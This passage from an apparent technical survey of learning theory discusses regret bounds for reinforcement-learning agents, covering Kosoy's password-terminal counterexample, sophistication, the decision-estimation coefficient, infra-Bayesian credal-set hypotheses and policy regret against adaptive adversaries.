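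There were good reasons to expect such a bound. The universal predictor already meets one of this kind, with a regret of at most $K$ bits. For bandits, Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy proved that regret grows like the square root of the prior's entropy, which measures how much information the agent lacks at the start. $K$ also measures how much there is to learn, so regret polynomial in $K$ seems about right. (The bound for bandits also grows with the number of arms, which turns out to matter.)

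### The password environment

Kosoy refutes this hope with an environment that works like a computer terminal. The agent types a 0 or a 1 at each step. If its first $n$ digits match the password, the terminal opens, and the agent earns a reward of 1 per step for as long as it keeps typing 0. Typing 1 closes the terminal again. If the digits are wrong, the screen clears and the agent starts over. Nothing else gives a reward. The terminal has no traps, since the agent can always try again.

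There are 1,048,576 passwords of 20 binary digits. An agent that never repeats a failed attempt needs about 524,000 attempts on average to find the right one. Each attempt takes 20 steps, so the search takes about 10.5 million steps, or 121 days at one step per second. For a password of 40 binary digits, it takes about 700,000 years.

Yet the environment is simple. Its program contains the terminal's rules, which take a fixed number of bits, and the 20-bit password. The diameter is only 39, because the longest trip starts after a wrong first digit, when the agent has to type 19 more digits to finish the failed attempt and then the 20 correct ones. (Kosoy gives the diameter as the length of the password, which is the time from an empty screen, but the difference does not affect the argument.) The diameter is small because it is calculated using the best policy for each trip, and the best policy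 for opening the terminal already contains the password.

To get a contradiction, choose a period that is far too short for the search but still exponential in the password's length, such as $T=2^{n/2}$ steps. The agent has time for at most $T/n$ attempts, so its chance of finding a random password is at most $2^{-n/2}/n$. It almost certainly earns nothing. The comparator types the password straight away and earns about $T-n$. Averaged over all passwords, the agent's regret is therefore close to $T$, and there must be at least one password for which it is no smaller than this average. Since $K$ is about $n$ and $D$ is less than $2n$, the hoped-for bound would require, up to a constant factor,

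$$2^{n/2}\;\le\;n^{\alpha+\beta}\,2^{\delta n/2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad 2^{(1-\delta)n/2}\;\le\;n^{\alpha+\beta}.$$

The left side grows exponentially with $n$ and the right side only polynomially, so the inequality fails for long passwords, whatever the constants. If $\alpha=\beta=1$, $\delta=1/2$ and $C=1$, and the rules of the terminal add nothing to $K$, the numbers are:

| Digits in the password | Steps | Regret | Hoped-for bound |
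|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,024 | about 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 60 | 1.07 billion | 1.07 billion | 234 million |
| 100 | $1.13\times10^{15}$ | $1.13\times10^{15}$ | $6.7\times10^{11}$ |

Larger exponents only mean that the bound first fails at a longer password.

UCRL2's regret bound still holds here because it grows with the number of states. The 20-digit terminal has about a million states, one for each string that can appear on the screen, so the bound is large enough to cover the regret from searching for the password.

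Passwords are also a milder problem than traps. An agent that tries every 20-digit password loses at most about 21 million units of reward and nothing after that, so its regret is sublinear. A regret bound with a factor of $2^K$ could still hold for passwords, but it would give almost no information about any environment with an interesting amount of structure.

### How little a failed attempt reveals

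$K$ measures how many bits the agent has to learn, but not how long each one takes. Each serious mistake by the universal predictor uses up at least one of its $K$ bits, but a failed attempt at the terminal rules out only one of a million passwords, which at first provides about 1.4 millionths of a bit.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early paper on AIXI, describes a similar contrast. An agent usually learns much more than one bit per cycle when it sees worked examples of a relation. If it has to learn the relation from reward alone, it needs at least as many cycles as the relation has bits, and often many more, because nearly all its early rewards are zero and carry little information.

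Suppose instead that the terminal's screen clears as soon as the agent types a wrong digit. The agent can then learn the digits one at a time. Even if its first guess is wrong at every position, it loses only $1+2+\dots+20=210$ steps on failed attempts and opens the terminal within 230 steps. The complexity is almost the same, and the diameter falls only from 39 to 20. A bound that depends only on $K$, $D$ and $T$ therefore can't distinguish a search that takes minutes from one that takes months.

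### How regret depends on the division of a prior

The regret at the original terminal is large because the comparator knows the password from the start, which no learner could. Kosoy therefore blames the usual definition of regret rather than the agent.

The comparator's information depends on how one writes the prior. In the two-button problem, if X and Y are equally likely, the comparator earns $T$ and every agent earns $T/2$ in expectation, so the Bayesian regret is $T/2$.

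If a fair coin inside a single environment decides which button is good, the comparator's expected reward is also only $T/2$, so every agent's regret is zero. But the agent's situation is the same as before, because each policy still produces each possible history with the same probability.

In general, the agent's average reward depends only on the mixture the prior produces, but the comparator's depends on how one divides the mixture into hypotheses. A finer division gives the comparator more information, so it can increase regret but never reduce it.

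Regret is useless as a measure of intelligence if the hypothesis specifies too little or too much. If the whole mixture counts as one hypothesis, the Bayes-optimal agent is its own comparator, so its regret is zero even if it never learns anything. If every random event counts as part of the hypothesis, the comparator knows every outcome in advance. An agent that bets on 1,000 fair coin tosses, with a reward of 1 for each correct guess, would then have an expected regret of 500, and no amount of experience would reduce it.

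Kosoy describes the choice in terms of two kinds of uncertainty. *Epistemic* uncertainty is about which hypothesis is true, and sublinear regret means that the agent eventually learns as much about this as it needs. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is the randomness within a hypothesis, and the agent only has to choose well given that randomness. A random password counts as aleatoric, like a coin toss.

### Sophistication

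Under the universal prior, environments with passwords are collectively too probable to ignore. If a 30-bit program needs a further string of 1,000 bits to complete it, each of the $2^{1000}$ resulting environments has a weight of only about $2^{-1030}$, but together they weigh $2^{-30}$, as much as one environment with a 30-bit program.

In 2019 Kosoy proposed to treat such a group as a single hypothesis, and to find the groups with a concept called *sophistication*, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) traces to work by Koppel in 1988. Sophistication measures how much of an object's shortest description is structure rather than noise. To define it, split the description of a string $x$ into a program $Q$, which must halt on every input, and an input $y$ for which $Q(y)=x$. The split has to be nearly as short as the best description of $x$:

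$$|Q|+|y|\;\le\;K(x)+c .$$

The sophistication of $x$ is the length of the shortest $Q$ that meets this condition for a small tolerance $c$. The program $Q$ contains the structure of $x$, and the input $y$ contains the rest.

A list of a million fair coin tosses has almost no sophistication, because $Q$ can print its input. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, a good code shortens the list to about 469,000 bits. $Q$ then has to contain a decoder suited to the bias, since printing the input would take a million bits. The decoder captures the bias, which is the list's structure, and the individual tosses are treated as noise. $Q$ must always halt, because otherwise it could be the universal machine itself for every string, and no string would have more than a fixed amount of structure.

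At the terminal, $Q$ contains the rules and $y$ is the password. If regret is measured against a comparator that knows only $Q$, the comparator still has to search for the password. An agent then has regret only for the time it takes to work out the rules, but it still has to learn whatever an informed learner would. At the terminal that clears after each wrong digit, a comparator that knows only the rules finds the password in about 125 steps on average, and an agent that ignored the feedback would have very large regret.

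Bandit theory has a precedent for such a comparator. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Limited Cognitive Load* (2023) splits an agent's regret into two parts. The first is the reward the agent gives up by aiming for a target that is easier to learn than the best action. The second, called *satisficing regret*, is its regret relative to that target. The agent chooses this target to limit what it has to learn, whereas Kosoy's comparator lacks information that no agent could obtain quickly.

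### The conjectured bound

Kosoy's 2023 version also includes a bound on ordinary regret, in which the comparator knows everything. If $P$ is the environment's sophistication, one could hope for

$$R_T\;\le\;C\,P^{\alpha}\,2^{\eta\,(K+c-P)}\,D^{\beta}\,T^{\delta},$$

again apart from logarithmic factors, where $\eta$ is another constant. The exponent $K+c-P$ is the amount of random information. Regret would thus be polynomial in the structure the agent has to learn and exponential only in what it has to guess. For an environment with 1,000 bits of structure and 20 random bits, the factor for complexity would be about $1000^{\alpha}\,2^{20\eta}$, where a bound exponential in all of $K$ would have $2^{1020\eta}$.

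Kosoy gave no proof, and the bound remains a conjecture. The right tolerance $c$ is also open, though Kosoy suggests $\log K$.

It isn't clear how often the bound would help. Highly sophisticated strings exist, but *From Entropy to Epiplexity* explains that nobody can point to a specific one, because of limits on what can be proved about Kolmogorov complexity. The time needed to run the best programs for these strings also grows faster than any computable function of the strings' sophistication. An agent with limited computing power would need a definition of structure that takes running time into account.

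The exponential factor is also much too large for some easy environments. When the terminal clears after each wrong digit, the agent needs at most 230 steps, but the bound still contains a factor of $2^{20\eta}$ because the 20 digits are just as random as before.

### Regular decision processes

In a *regular decision process*, the next observation and reward can depend on the whole history, but only through the state of a finite-state machine that reads the history step by step. The agent does not know the machine. Kosoy asked for a regret bound in this setting as a first step towards learning a representation, before finding that the setting had already been named and studied.

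*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (Ronca and De Giacomo, 2021) gives the example of an agent that crosses a grid two cells wide. An enemy guards each column and stands in one of its two cells with a certain probability. Each enemy has two such probabilities and switches from one to the other every time the agent runs into any enemy. The current screen does not show whether the agent has hit an odd or an even number of enemies, so the agent has to remember this to predict where the next enemy will be.

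A password needs few machine states if the screen shows each digit as the agent types it, because the machine only has to track how many digits have been typed and whether they were all correct. A 20-digit password takes 40 states, compared with a million in the MDP. A bound polynomial in the number of machine states therefore fails in the same way as one polynomial in $K$.

Ronca and De Giacomo avoid the problem by adding a parameter called *reachability*, written $\rho$. If an agent chooses its actions uniformly at random for as many steps as the machine has states, it has some probability of reaching each state it could possibly reach in that time, and $\rho$ is the smallest of these probabilities. They prove that an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in a number of steps polynomial in $1/\rho$, the number of machine states and several other quantities, such as how easily random behaviour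 distinguishes two states. In the grid, $\rho$ is 1/2. At the 20-digit terminal, 40 random steps allow two attempts, so $\rho$ is about 1 in 524,000 and the guarantee allows enough steps to search for the password.

This is not a regret bound, because it does not count the reward the agent loses while learning and it lets the agent restart at any time. The researchers show that the result needs all of its parameters, assuming a standard problem in cryptography is hard.

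Kosoy considers high reachability an interesting starting point but clearly too strong a requirement. The terminal that clears after each wrong digit supports this view. Random typing almost never opens it, so its reachability is tiny, but an agent that remembers its mistakes learns the password in minutes. The relevant measure is how fast an agent can learn when it chooses its actions well.

### The decision-estimation coefficient

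Kosoy also suggested a more general conjecture for families of MDPs, with an extra factor that is polynomial in the family's *dimension*. Learning theory has long had such measures of difficulty for tasks like classification, but not for reinforcement learning. Kosoy later noted that Foster, Kakade and colleagues had already made significant progress in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021).

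Their measure, the *decision-estimation coefficient*, applies to a class $\mathcal M$ of models, one of which is the true environment. The agent makes one decision per round. A decision can be a single action or a policy for a whole episode, after which the environment starts again, so no mistake carries over. Let $f^M(\pi)$ be the expected reward of decision $\pi$ in model $M$, and let $\pi_M$ be the best decision there. Given a reference model $\overline M$, which one can think of as the agent's current guess, the coefficient is

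$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M,\overline M)=\min_{p}\ \max_{M\in\mathcal M}\ \mathbb E_{\pi\sim p}\Big[f^M(\pi_M)-f^M(\pi)-\gamma\,H^2\big(M(\pi),\overline M(\pi)\big)\Big].$$

The agent picks a distribution $p$ over decisions, and an opponent then picks the true model. The first two terms are the agent's regret in that round. $H^2$, the squared Hellinger distance, measures how clearly the outcome of the decision would distinguish the true model from the guess. It is 0 if both models give every outcome the same probability, and 2 if no outcome is possible under both. $\gamma$ sets how much regret the agent will accept to gain information. A large coefficient means that the agent can lose a lot of reward without finding out that its guess is wrong.

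For passwords, one can work out the coefficient by hand. Let a round be one attempt, and let the class contain $N$ terminals, each with a different password, and a broken terminal that never opens. Take the broken one as the reference. If the agent tries password $i$ with probability $p_i$, then at the terminal with that password its expected regret is $1-p_i$. Only the correct password gives a different result from the broken terminal, so the expected value of $H^2$ is $2p_i$. The expression in the definition is therefore $1-(1+2\gamma)p_i$. The agent does best to try all passwords equally often, which gives

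$$\mathrm{dec}_\gamma=\max\Big(0,\;1-\frac{1+2\gamma}{N}\Big).$$

With $N=2^{20}$, the coefficient is still 0.998 at $\gamma=1{,}000$. It reaches zero only when $\gamma$ is about 524,000, the average number of attempts in the search.

If the screen instead clears after each wrong digit and the broken terminal is left out, the coefficient is zero from $\gamma=1.71$ onwards, however long the password is. This holds when the reference is any weighted average of the other terminals. The agent achieves it by typing, at each position, the digit that this average makes more likely. If the true terminal rejects the attempt at some digit, the probability of a rejection at exactly that point was at most one half under the average, so $H^2$ is at least $2-\sqrt2$, or 0.59. If the true terminal accepts all the digits, there is no regret.

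### From the coefficient to regret

To turn the coefficient into an algorithm, Foster and colleagues estimate a model from the data so far, use it as the reference, and draw the next decision from the best distribution $p$. Each round then brings either little regret or useful information. Apart from constants and logarithms, total regret is at most of order

$$\min_\gamma\ \max\big\{\mathrm{dec}_\gamma(\mathcal M)\cdot T,\ \ \gamma\log|\mathcal M|\big\}$$

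for a class of $|\mathcal M|$ models, where the coefficient is for the worst reference. At the terminal that clears after each wrong digit, $\log|\mathcal M|$ is 13.9, so the bound is of the order of 24 failed attempts. The true maximum is 20. For an ordinary bandit with $A$ arms, the coefficient is about $A/\gamma$, which leads to the familiar rate of $\sqrt{AT}$.

The bound Kosoy first hoped for lacked the coefficient $\gamma$, which measures how much regret an agent incurs per unit of information it gains. If $K$ bits are needed to pick out a model from the class, $\log|\mathcal M|$ is proportional to $K$, so this bound depends polynomially on the amount of information. But it also multiplies that amount by $\gamma$, which $K$ does not limit. Including $\gamma$ does not make a demanding regret bound achievable for the class of all simple environments without traps, since that class contains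 every password terminal. The coefficient can help in choosing a smaller class where an agent could meet such a bound.

Their lower bound from 2021 considered only references inside the class, which can make a problem look too easy. Without the broken terminal, every reference in the class has a known password. The agent can test that password in one attempt, so the coefficient drops to zero at $\gamma=1/2$, although the search takes just as long. Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, proved a lower bound that also allows averages of models as references. Their version of the coefficient puts a fixed limit on the information instead of a penalty. For the 20-digit terminal, it stays close to 1 until about half a million attempts, so regret must grow linearly until roughly that point.

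### How tight the bounds are

The upper and lower bounds now match except for the error in estimating the model, which is at most about $\log|\mathcal M|$. In a linear bandit, for example, where reward is a weighted sum of $d$ features of the action, the coefficient gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{dT}$, but the best possible regret is of order $d\sqrt T$, so with 100 features the lower bound is ten times too low.

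Chen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction*, added a second quantity that measures how hard it is to identify a good decision. This closes the gap, up to polynomial factors, for every class that contains all averages of its own models. For bandits with any structure, it also determines which classes are learnable, though its upper and lower bounds on the learning time can differ exponentially. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2025), in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs*, call the gap for general classes "largely unsolved".

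There may be no simple measure that does better. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2025) proved that no dimension of the usual combinatorial kind can determine how many tries an agent needs to find the best arm. Such a dimension is large whenever some finite set of actions is enough to show that it is. The proof takes a class with a large dimension and adds one action whose reward encodes the best of the others, like a key that displays the password. The agent now needs only two tries, but the dimension is as large as before because the old actions are all still there.

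Brukhim and colleagues also constructed a class in which two tries are always enough, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find which two to make unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. The decision-estimation coefficient measures only rounds of interaction, so a class can have a small coefficient and still require more computation than any real agent could perform.

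## Environments more complex than the agent

Every regret bound described so far assumes that the true environment belongs to the class that the bound covers, in which case learning theorists call the problem *realizable*. An agent in the physical world cannot rely on this assumption, because the world is far more complex than anything the agent can represent. A useful guarantee has to allow for errors in the agent's hypotheses, let a hypothesis describe only part of the world, or compare the agent with a less demanding benchmark than the best policy.

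### Why the hypotheses leave out the truth

A hypothesis is useful to an agent only if the agent can work out what to do if it is true. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* points out that this usually requires the agent to simulate the hypothesis. But the world contains the agent's own computer and much more, so no agent can simulate all of it. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, add that a family of hypotheses large enough to include the exact laws of physics would be too large to learn from.

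More computing power would not entirely solve the problem, because the world may contain other agents. Suppose Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her. Alice then has to simulate Bob simulating Alice, and so on without end. An agent's beliefs contain a *grain of truth* if they give some weight to the environment it is in, including any other agents. AIXI's beliefs lack a grain of truth when it meets a copy of itself, because its hypotheses are the computable environments and an environment that contains AIXI is not computable.

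Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoided this problem with *reflective oracles*. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. When any definite answer would make itself false, it answers at random. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses these oracles for agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, so each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent in it. The class of hypotheses includes every computable universe, and the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth. Each agent then comes to play a nearly best response to its own beliefs.

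This is not a regret bound, since the best response to mistaken beliefs about untried actions may earn much less than the best policy. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* adds the objection that there are many reflective oracles and all the agents must use the same one, so somebody would have to coordinate their design.

### Linear regret outside the class

A regret bound for a class of environments gives no information about an agent's performance outside that class. Suppose an agent has two hypotheses about a bandit with three arms. Under the first, the left arm gives a reward with probability 0.6 and the middle arm with probability 0.4. Under the second, these probabilities are swapped. Under both, the right arm never gives a reward. An agent that quickly learns whether the left or middle arm is better, and never pulls the right arm, has very low regret under both hypotheses.

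In fact, the first hypothesis is correct about the left and middle arms, but the right arm pays with probability 0.9. The agent loses at least 0.3 per pull, or 300,000 over a million pulls. It never discovers the error, because the two arms it pulls pay as the first hypothesis predicts.

### An allowance for error

One remedy is a bound that grows with the error in the agent's hypotheses. If $\mathcal H$ is the class of hypotheses and $\mu^*$ is the true environment, the bound has the form

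$$R_T(\pi,\mu^*)\;\le\;o(T)+T\cdot\inf_{\mu\in\mathcal H}d(\mu,\mu^*).$$

The term $o(T)$ is ordinary sublinear regret. The distance $d$ measures how much reward per step an agent might lose by mistaking one environment for the other, and the infimum is the distance to the nearest hypothesis.

Suppose the nearest hypothesis in a bandit is wrong by at most 0.01 about each arm's rate. The agent may then judge an arm with a rate of 0.49 to be as good as one with a rate of 0.51, and lose 0.02 on every pull indefinitely. If $d$ is twice the largest error, the second term covers exactly this loss, which is 20,000 over a million pulls. In the three-arm example, the largest error is 0.9, so the second term is $1.8\,T$. This is more than any agent could lose, so the bound is vacuous.

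Zanette and colleagues proved a bound of this kind, although their hypotheses concern the values of actions rather than the environment itself. Appel and Kosoy object that such bounds typically require a hypothesis to be nearly right in every state, whereas realistic approximations are accurate only within some region. If a delivery robot's map is perfect for the city but useless for the countryside, the distance $d$ is large even if the robot never leaves the city.

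### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

In Kosoy's *infra-Bayesianism*, a hypothesis can be true without being complete. A hypothesis $M$ maps each action $a$ to a set $M(a)$ of probability distributions over outcomes. A closed, convex set of this kind is called a *credal set*. An environment satisfies $M$ if its distribution always lies in the set for the chosen action. Within that set, the distribution may change from step to step and depend on everything the agent has done. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* presents the theory as an answer to non-realizability and the grain-of-truth problem. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can describe the movement of objects with fixed probabilities but can only give bounds on what people will do.

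An action is worth what it earns in the worst case that the hypothesis permits:

$$f^M(a)=\min_{p\in M(a)}\mathbb E_p[r].$$

The comparator earns the best value that anyone could guarantee from knowing $M$ alone, and regret is the largest shortfall in any environment $\theta$ that satisfies $M$:

$$R_T(\pi,M)=\max_{\theta\,\models\,M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb E_\theta^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t\Big]\Big).$$

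Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with a probability that may change from pull to pull, and the agent knows only that this probability stays between 0.3 and 0.7. Arm B gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.4. The guaranteed expected rewards per pull are 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so the comparator expects to earn 400 in 1,000 pulls. An agent that always pulls B has zero regret, even if A's probability was 0.7 throughout and pulling A would have earned 300 more on average. An agent that always pulls A may expect to earn only 300, so its regret is 100.

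The agent has something to learn if one of two arms gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the other may do anything, and the agent does not know which is which. The comparator earns 3,000 in 10,000 pulls. The agent can start with the right arm and switch permanently to the left if its total reward falls 150 below 0.3 times the number of pulls.

If the right arm has the guarantee, the agent has at most about a 1% chance of switching because of bad luck, so it loses at most 33 on average this way. If the left arm has it, the agent loses about 150 before switching and nothing on average afterwards. If the right arm gives high rewards without the guarantee, the agent never finds out which arm has the guarantee, but it doesn't need to know.

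Several hypotheses can be true at once. Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret under every hypothesis in its class earns at least about as much as the best of the true ones guarantees. If the class also contains a true hypothesis that A always pays 0.7, the agent must eventually earn nearly 0.7 per pull. The agent's caution therefore depends on what its hypotheses can express.

The allowance for error fits into the same framework. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* replaces an ordinary hypothesis $\mu$ with one that permits every environment $\mu'$ but adds $d(\mu,\mu')$ to the agent's reward there. This bonus means the worst case is rarely far from $\mu$. A regret bound for the new hypotheses then gives a regret bound for the original ones, with an added misspecification term.

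### Theorems for imprecise bandits

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) proves a regret bound for bandits whose hypotheses are credal sets. In one example, a doctor chooses the doses of several drugs each month for a patient with three possible symptoms. Two symptoms depend on the doses through known formulas with five unknown constants, which differ between patients. The third is unpredictable and may depend on the patient's whole history.

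The algorithm keeps a set of plausible hypotheses and picks the one that guarantees the most. It then repeats that hypothesis's best arm until the results are enough to narrow the set substantially. If the rewards live up to the guarantee, the agent loses nothing. If they fall short, the average outcome counts against the hypothesis. Apart from constants, logarithms and a term that does not grow with time, the expected regret is at most

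$$\frac{\kappa}{s}\,Z^2\,W^{5/6}\sqrt T .$$

Here $Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and $W$ is the number of linear equations that each hypothesis imposes on the average outcome. The other two quantities, $\kappa$, which resembles the condition number of a matrix, and $s$, which is the sine of an angle, have no counterpart in the classical theory. When $s$ is small, an outcome can nearly satisfy a hypothesis's equations and still be far from every outcome the hypothesis allows. In a master's thesis with the same title, Kosoy (2024) proved lower bounds showing that neither $\kappa$ nor $s$ can simply be dropped from the bound.

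For the patient, $\kappa$ is at most 12, $s$ is 1, $Z$ is 10 and $W$ is 5, so the bound is about $4{,}600\sqrt T$. This bound falls below $T$ only after 21 million months. As with UCRL2, the agent may learn much sooner than that.

The theorem does not cover the interval from 0.3 to 0.7. It requires each hypothesis to fix averages through equations, so if the reward is the only feedback, a hypothesis must either give an arm's exact rate or leave it entirely unspecified. Kosoy notes that hypotheses that only set a limit on the average reward often have poor regret bounds. For instance, if each hypothesis guarantees an average reward of 0.3 on one arm out of a million and nothing on the others, the agent may have to try the arms one by one, as if guessing a password.

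Appel and Kosoy then built a general theory by extending the decision-estimation coefficient to credal sets. Their regret bound has an extra term because an agent's predictions can now be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. For example, suppose the hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the reward is always 0.8. An agent that keeps predicting 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis but overestimates the reward every time.

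The algorithm runs an imaginary prediction market to control both kinds of error. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who profits when the market's predictions stray from what the hypothesis allows. Another bettor, the pessimist, profits when rewards fall short of the predictions. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can keep winning, because its wealth can't exceed that total, so neither kind of error can keep accumulating. Over a million rounds, the predictions overestimate total reward by at most about 4,700 with 99% probability.

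The theory shows which classes allow regret of order $T^p$ for some $p$ below 1, as long as the estimation errors are sublinear, though there is a sizable gap between its upper and lower bounds. It also covers *robust MDPs*, in which each action has a credal set over possible next states and rewards. For $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states and $A$ actions, regret is at most of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$. With rewards scaled the same way, an earlier bound by Tian and colleagues was of order $H(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With 10 states and 4 actions, the new bound becomes lower after about 40 million episodes.

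Both results measure regret against the guaranteed value. Tian and colleagues had shown that if regret is measured against the best action in hindsight instead, it must grow exponentially with episode length in some robust MDPs.

### Unassigned probability in AIXI's beliefs

AIXI's beliefs can also be read as credal sets. Some of the programs it considers stop producing output, and no algorithm can remove them all. The probabilities AIXI gives to the next observations can therefore add up to less than 1. One common interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is just as natural to interpret it as complete ignorance about what comes next.

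Suppose AIXI assigns a probability of 0.5 to a reward of 1 and 0.3 to a reward of 0, which leaves 0.2 unassigned. If the missing 0.2 means death, the expected reward is 0.5. If it means ignorance, the expected reward lies between 0.5 and 0.7, so the worst case is 0.5. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for discounted rewards, the value under ignorance equals AIXI's usual value. AIXI was therefore already maximizing a guaranteed value in this limited sense. For other goals, the two interpretations can give different values. If the unknown outcome could be worth −1, the value would be 0.3 under ignorance but still 0.5 under death.

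This gives AIXI no regret bound for environments outside its class. Its ignorance comes from programs that stop, whereas Kosoy's hypotheses leave part of the world unspecified by design. Universal prediction does have a guarantee that covers only part of the world, as Kosoy's hypotheses do. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* cites a theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showing that a version of the universal predictor learns to predict a computable part of a sequence even when the whole sequence is uncomputable. Whether something similar holds for agents is an open question.

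### A simple agent in any environment

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) keeps ordinary environments and weakens the comparator. Its agent, which can face any environment, uses a fixed rule to reduce every history to one of a small number of agent states, such as the last few frames of a video. The agent keeps a table of estimated future reward for each agent state and action, with a bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and plans further ahead as it gains experience.

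The comparator is the best policy whose average reward settles down quickly. Let $\lambda_\pi$ be the long-run average reward of policy $\pi$, and let $\lambda_\pi(h,n)$ be its expected average over the next $n$ steps after history $h$. The *averaging time* of $\pi$ is the smallest $\tau$ for which

$$\big|\lambda_\pi(h,n)-\lambda_\pi\big|\le\frac{\tau}{n}\qquad\text{for every } h \text{ and } n.$$

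Compared with the best policy whose averaging time is at most $\tau$, the agent's regret is at most of order

$$\big(\sqrt{SA}+\tau\big)T^{4/5}+SA\,T^{1/5}+\tau^5+\Delta_\tau T,$$

apart from logarithms. $S$ is now the number of agent states. The *distortion* $\Delta_\tau$ measures how much information the agent's rule throws away. It is the largest difference in attainable discounted reward between two histories that the agent cannot tell apart, for the same next action and for planning horizons of $\tau$ or longer.

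The bound depends on the environment's complexity only through the distortion. With 10 agent states, 4 actions and an averaging time of 20, the average loss beyond the distortion falls to 0.1 after about 1.3 trillion steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Dong and colleagues simulated an agent running a service station where each customer pays \$1 on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs 50 cents, while slow service is free but finishes at each step with probability 1/2. The number of new customers depends on the longest service among the last dozen, but the agent state records only whether a customer is present. Always serving fast is best and earns 50 cents per step. Dong and colleagues compared their agent with two others, one that estimated the arrival rate without experimenting and one that tried fast service occasionally. Both of these stayed with slow service, while their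 agent eventually learned that faster service brings more customers.

Traps still cause difficulty, however. In the two-button problem, every policy earns 1 per step after the right button and 0 after the wrong one, so no policy has a finite averaging time. The bound then holds trivially, because there is no policy to compare the agent with.

### Policy regret

The service station, opponents and customers all respond to what the agent does. In the definition of regret used so far, the comparator acts from the first step and the environment responds to the comparator's actions. Much of the theory of adversarial bandits instead uses *external regret*, which holds the environment's responses to the agent's actual behaviour fixed and compares the agent's reward with what a different action would have earned at each step.

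Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, argued that external regret loses its meaning when the adversary reacts. Write $r_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ for the reward at step $t$ after actions $x_1,\dots,x_t$. If the agent plays $X_1,X_2,\dots$, its external regret against always playing $y$ is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)-r_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big],$$

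while its *policy regret* is

$$\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(y,\dots,y)-\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^T r_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\Big].$$

Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if neither does. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other player earns nothing. The opponent cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that always defects earns about 201, and one that always cooperates earns 600. But the defector has zero external regret, because cooperating in any single round would have earned it less in that round. The cooperator has an external regret of 400, the extra amount it would have earned by always defecting if the opponent had still cooperated every time. Policy regret ranks the two agents more sensibly, with 399 for the defector and zero for the cooperator.

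A similar question arises when an agent plays a single round against an exact copy of itself. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* can treat their own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and therefore cooperate. This looks like a mistake only if one holds the copy's choice fixed.

Arora and colleagues proved that no agent can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. Their adversary punishes the agent forever if it takes a particular first action, so it is another form of trap. In *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024), an opponent that responds only to the agent's first policy has the same effect.

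If the adversary remembers only the last $m$ actions, the agent can use an ordinary bandit algorithm and repeat each action for a batch of $b$ steps. Only the first $m$ steps of a batch still depend on earlier choices. If the algorithm's external regret after $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, its policy regret is at most

$$b\,R(T/b)+\frac{Tm}{b}+b .$$

With $R(J)=\sqrt J$, a memory of one action and batches of 100, the bound on policy regret is 20,100 over a million steps. With the best batch size, the bound grows like $T^{2/3}$.

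*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) gives an upper bound on policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ for games with hidden states, and a lower bound that grows at the same rate. The result requires that the opponent has limited memory, that small changes in the agent's policy change the opponent's response only slightly, and that the agent's observations reveal enough about the hidden state. An opponent with memory length $m$ adds only a term proportional to $m\log T$ to the regret bound.

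### Data and computation

As the example from Brukhim and colleagues showed, a class that takes little data to learn may still take far too much computation. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* includes a theorem that a countable class is learnable if every finite subset of it is. But the theorem does not limit how long the agent takes to learn or how much it has to compute.

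In Appel and Kosoy's prediction market, for example, the bound on total inaccuracy grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. At 99% confidence, it is about 12 for a thousand hypotheses and about 75 for $2^{100}$. But the market has a bettor for every hypothesis, so with $2^{100}$ hypotheses a computer would have to update about $10^{30}$ accounts at every step.

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that when hypotheses contain traps, coming close to the best average performance is NP-hard, even if there are only a few hypotheses and each is a deterministic MDP with few states.

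| Environments | Regret guarantee | Polynomial-time algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| MDPs with few states and no traps | order $\sqrt T$ | known |
| A few small MDPs with traps | none in general | approximating the best average is NP-hard |
| Robust MDPs with few states, in episodes | order $\sqrt T$ against the guaranteed value | open for order $\sqrt T$ |
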